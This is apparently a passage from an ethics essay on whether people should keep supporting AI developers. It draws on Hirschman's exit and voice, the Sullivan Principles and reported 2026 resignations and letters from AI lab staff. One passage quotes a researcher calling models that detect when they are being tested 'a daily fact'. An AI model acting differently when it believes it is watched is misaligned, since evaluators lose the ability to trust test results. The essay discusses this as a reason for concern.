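By contrast, a safety researcher who makes the company's own models less dangerous could find that her work matters more once the company has become careless. She loses her justification only if the breach also stops her from doing that work, for instance because executives no longer have to listen to her team before a release.

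The fifth premise fails for a donor whose money is already spent, because she has no support left to withdraw. A supporter who must withdraw does not always have to do so immediately. The doctors in the Rwandan camps could not decently have left during the cholera epidemic, and a tester who has found a dangerous flaw should report it before she resigns.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to speak up. Loyalty is therefore different from silence, although a loyal employee and a silent one can look alike from outside.

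Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even when lorries were taking their customers. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so few people were left to complain, and public money covered the losses. AI companies could have the same problem. If 20 of a company's 100 safety staff would object to a rushed release, and all 20 resign over the first one, the second may go ahead unopposed.

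A supporter who stays to argue risks being heard without changing anything. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the Johnson administration's resident dissenters. Their colleagues heard them out, knew in advance what they would say, and carried on with the war. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty, while everyone else could feel that the government had considered both sides. An AI company that prides itself on open debate may be especially good at hearing its staff's objections without acting on them.

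Hirschman also pointed out that people who leave an organization can still be affected by what it does. A parent who moves a child from a bad state school to a private one still lives among people the state schools taught. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company is still exposed to what it builds, so she has good reason to keep speaking out after she leaves.

Staying and saying nothing is the hardest choice to defend, because the employee still contributes her work, tells the company's leaders nothing new, and lets outsiders assume she approves. Silence can make sense for a few weeks while she gathers evidence, but over several years it is hard to distinguish from indifference.

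### Making a threat to leave believable

As with the 20 engineers who said they would resign over a skipped test, a threat to leave works only if the company believes it. Suppose that breaking a commitment would save a company 100, in millions of dollars, and that losing its supporters over it would cost 300. If *p* is the chance that they would leave, the threat deters the company only when:

300 × *p* > 100, so *p* > 1/3

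If the company is certain that its supporters will never leave, it can break any commitment that is at all inconvenient to keep and expect to lose nothing. Their affection for the company doesn't change this, and neither do the essays they write about their concerns.

Supporters who will leave anyway have no influence of this kind either. If 60 per cent would leave after a breach but 40 per cent would leave without one, the company's loss from the breach is only 0.2 × 300, or 60. A threat to leave after a breach therefore has to include a promise to stay if there isn't one.

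Supporters who justify helping a developer because it is the least bad one weaken their threat to withdraw. Suppose a company scores 8 out of 10 for caution and its most cautious rival scores 3. If the company's supporters have said they will always back the most cautious developer, it can fall to 4 without losing any of them. Supporters who want the company to stay more cautious than that have to name a level below which they will help no developer.

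Leaving still has a point after a company has broken the commitment, even though the threat of leaving didn't prevent the breach. The company and other developers watching it will learn from what its supporters do. If the company had put the chance of their leaving at 50 per cent and they all stayed, it might put it at 20 per cent next time, and then another breach would be worth the risk.

The calculation also depends on who is threatening to leave. A company badly needs its investors and the engineers who train its models. If its safety staff mostly slow it down, a reckless executive might be glad to see them go and worry only about how their departure looked. The people with the best reasons to stay at a careless company may therefore have the least leverage, unless the investors and engineers agree to leave with them.

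### Coxon leaves, and Hubinger and Marks stay

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

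Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He described models that can detect when someone is testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, and that he claimed both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but not that it was fake.

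He rejected the idea that it is acceptable for a private company to take this risk because its rivals would take it less carefully. Anthropic could not have kept him by following its policies fully, so his resignation is not an example of conditional support.

He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That makes it harder to accuse him of trying to profit from the attention, though he told Axios that he still owned shares in OpenAI. His short stay also means he had seen less of the company than the colleagues who answered him.

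One of them was Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Coxon was right about the fear inside the company, and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, gave no percentage, but wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior staff were generally more worried. He thought developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He wrote that researchers could nudge models towards better behaviour but had no way to align them reliably. The plan, so far as there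 was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He worked at Anthropic because he hoped to make the worst outcomes less likely.

The same beliefs could require a pretraining researcher like Coxon to leave and permit safety researchers like Hubinger and Marks to stay. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so by resigning he stopped contributing directly to what he feared. Hubinger and Marks work on making models safer, and if they succeed they reduce the danger. Staying would no longer be permissible if their research made little difference to what the company released, and they are better placed than anyone outside to know whether it does.

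Coxon probably would not have done more good by staying and arguing, because a researcher four months into a job has little influence, and his posts had 169 million views within five days. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) compares that with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo thinks that Coxon's warning spread because senior people still inside the companies confirmed it. This guess is plausible, and if it is right, Coxon's resignation and their confirmation made each other more effective.

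However, expressing views does not guarantee results. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do, which was a little unfair, since one of Coxon's posts suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo objected that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. Hirschman would have recognised the danger, because a company that agrees with its critics can be harder to change than one that argues with them.

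### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several companies jointly published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

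A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Marks signed, and later wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

The letter was useful because it showed each signatory how many colleagues shared the worry, and it weakened the excuse that nobody in the industry would accept a slowdown. But the signatories asked for very little. As Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to prepare ways of coordinating later and did not call for anyone to change pace now.

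They also addressed the government rather than their employers. Several of the employers' leaders signed too, including Amodei, and an employee is hardly defying the chief executive by signing the same letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that, earlier in the year, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had urged their own employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, a request their bosses could grant or refuse themselves.

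The July signatories also did not say what they would do if nothing happened. The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023 threatened to leave, and they got what they wanted within days. The 533 signatories from Anthropic equaled about a tenth of its November staff. If even half of them had said they would stop work on more capable models on a set date unless the company met certain terms, its leaders would have had to consider how losing them would affect the company.

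### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and the first black director of General Motors, set such a date for American companies in South Africa. In 1977, during apartheid, he published a code of conduct for American employers there. Twelve companies signed it at first, and more than 150 eventually did.

The signatories had to desegregate their workplaces and canteens, pay people equally for equal work, train and promote black employees, and help improve housing, schools and health outside work. In 1984 Sullivan added a requirement that they work against the apartheid laws. Arthur D. Little, an American consulting firm, graded the companies each year, relying heavily on the companies' own reports.

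In 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid, and said he would call on the companies to leave if it did not. Apartheid was still in place in June 1987, so he asked American companies to leave within nine months and asked the United States to cut off trade. He thought the code had improved working life for many people, but black South Africans still could not vote in national elections.

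Sullivan's terms included a public deadline, a trigger that anyone could check, and a stated response, which are much of what a good condition needs. Their weakness was that the response depended on other people. Many signatories ignored his call and continued to follow the code without him. A government that expected this had less reason to fear the deadline. A careers adviser who says "I'll tell everyone to leave" has the same problem, but an engineer can carry out a threat to leave without anyone else's cooperation.

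The evidence on what the code achieved is mixed. The annual reports recorded desegregated facilities and large sums spent on schools and training, which helped the people they reached, even if the companies described them generously. But American firms employed only about 1 per cent of black South African workers, so the code could not have changed the country much through its effects on their staff. Elizabeth Schmidt argued in *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* (1980) that it mainly gave companies a respectable reason to stay, though it may have done that and helped their workers too.

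The evidence that leaving worked better is also weak. *The Effect of Socially Responsible Investment Activism on the Financial Markets* (Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, 1999) found that sanctions and corporate withdrawals had little visible effect on South African share prices. Some departures changed little. General Motors sold its business to local managers, who carried on making its cars under licence. The damage was much greater when Chase Manhattan and other banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the government had to freeze repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks were partly protecting their own money, but South Africa couldn't easily replace the credit they withdrew.

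Apartheid ended between 1990 and 1994, after decades of resistance inside the country and the end of the Cold War, so nobody can say exactly how much Sullivan contributed. His example does show that someone can cooperate for years in good faith, decide in advance what would count as failure, and then admit it, though few supporters of AI companies have set a date for judging whether their support has failed.

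### What is left to withdraw

A donor whose money has been spent can't take it back unless the grant agreement allows it. They can refuse to renew the grant, give up any board seat that no longer gives them influence, and say publicly why. The public statement may matter most, since a well-known donor gives a developer respectability that outlasts the money. They can also fund people who scrutinise the company.

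A shareholder can sell, but this takes almost nothing away from the company and mainly stops the seller from profiting. Someone with enough votes to influence the company might do more good by keeping the shares and voting, as long as they can say what they have changed. A small investor has no such reason to keep them. Either way, a supporter who must withdraw should not buy new shares from the company.

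A recommender must correct their old advice as well as stop giving it, because people may still be persuaded by it. A careers adviser should change the listing, explain the change there, and write to the people who took jobs because of it. Those people may decide to stay, but they should be able to reconsider with what the adviser now knows.

An employee can completely stop contributing, though the company will keep using what she has already built. She may not have to leave. An engineer could move from pretraining to protecting models from theft, if the company allows it and she thinks that work does more good than harm. The move counts as withdrawal only if no one else has to make up for it by giving her old team more help.

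Employees who leave can also lose the freedom to criticise the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back shares anyone had earned, and it released most former staff from the agreements. Anyone joining a developer should first read its terms for leaving.

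### What past supporters owe

People who withdraw may still have duties because of the help they gave. The least demanding is to correct what they said. A supporter who told a newspaper that a company was safe, and no longer believes it, should say so just as publicly. This duty remains even if the statement was an honest mistake, because readers are still relying on it. Embarrassment doesn't remove it either, although people who have just changed their minds deserve some patience while they work out what they now think.

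They should also disclose what they know and what they stand to gain. A former employee may have seen tests that the company never published. She shouldn't reveal how to steal a model or make a weapon, and she may have legal duties of confidentiality, but she can take evidence of serious danger to a regulator. A California law, SB 53, now protects some safety staff at frontier developers who do this. Coxon's statement that he still owned OpenAI shares was useful because it let people consider his interests when judging his criticism of both companies.

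Repair is more demanding, and depends more on how much the supporter was to blame and how much she profited. Even a supporter who acted permissibly may feel some moral residue, but it would be harsh to demand a large payment from someone who made a reasonable mistake and gained nothing. Suppose instead that an engineer made $2 million from her shares, half of it after she learned that executives were ignoring test results that showed danger. She has little claim to keep the second million. If the company's models have not yet hurt anyone she could compensate, she could spend that money on making the next release safer, for example by paying for independent tests or legal advice for colleagues who want to report what they have seen.
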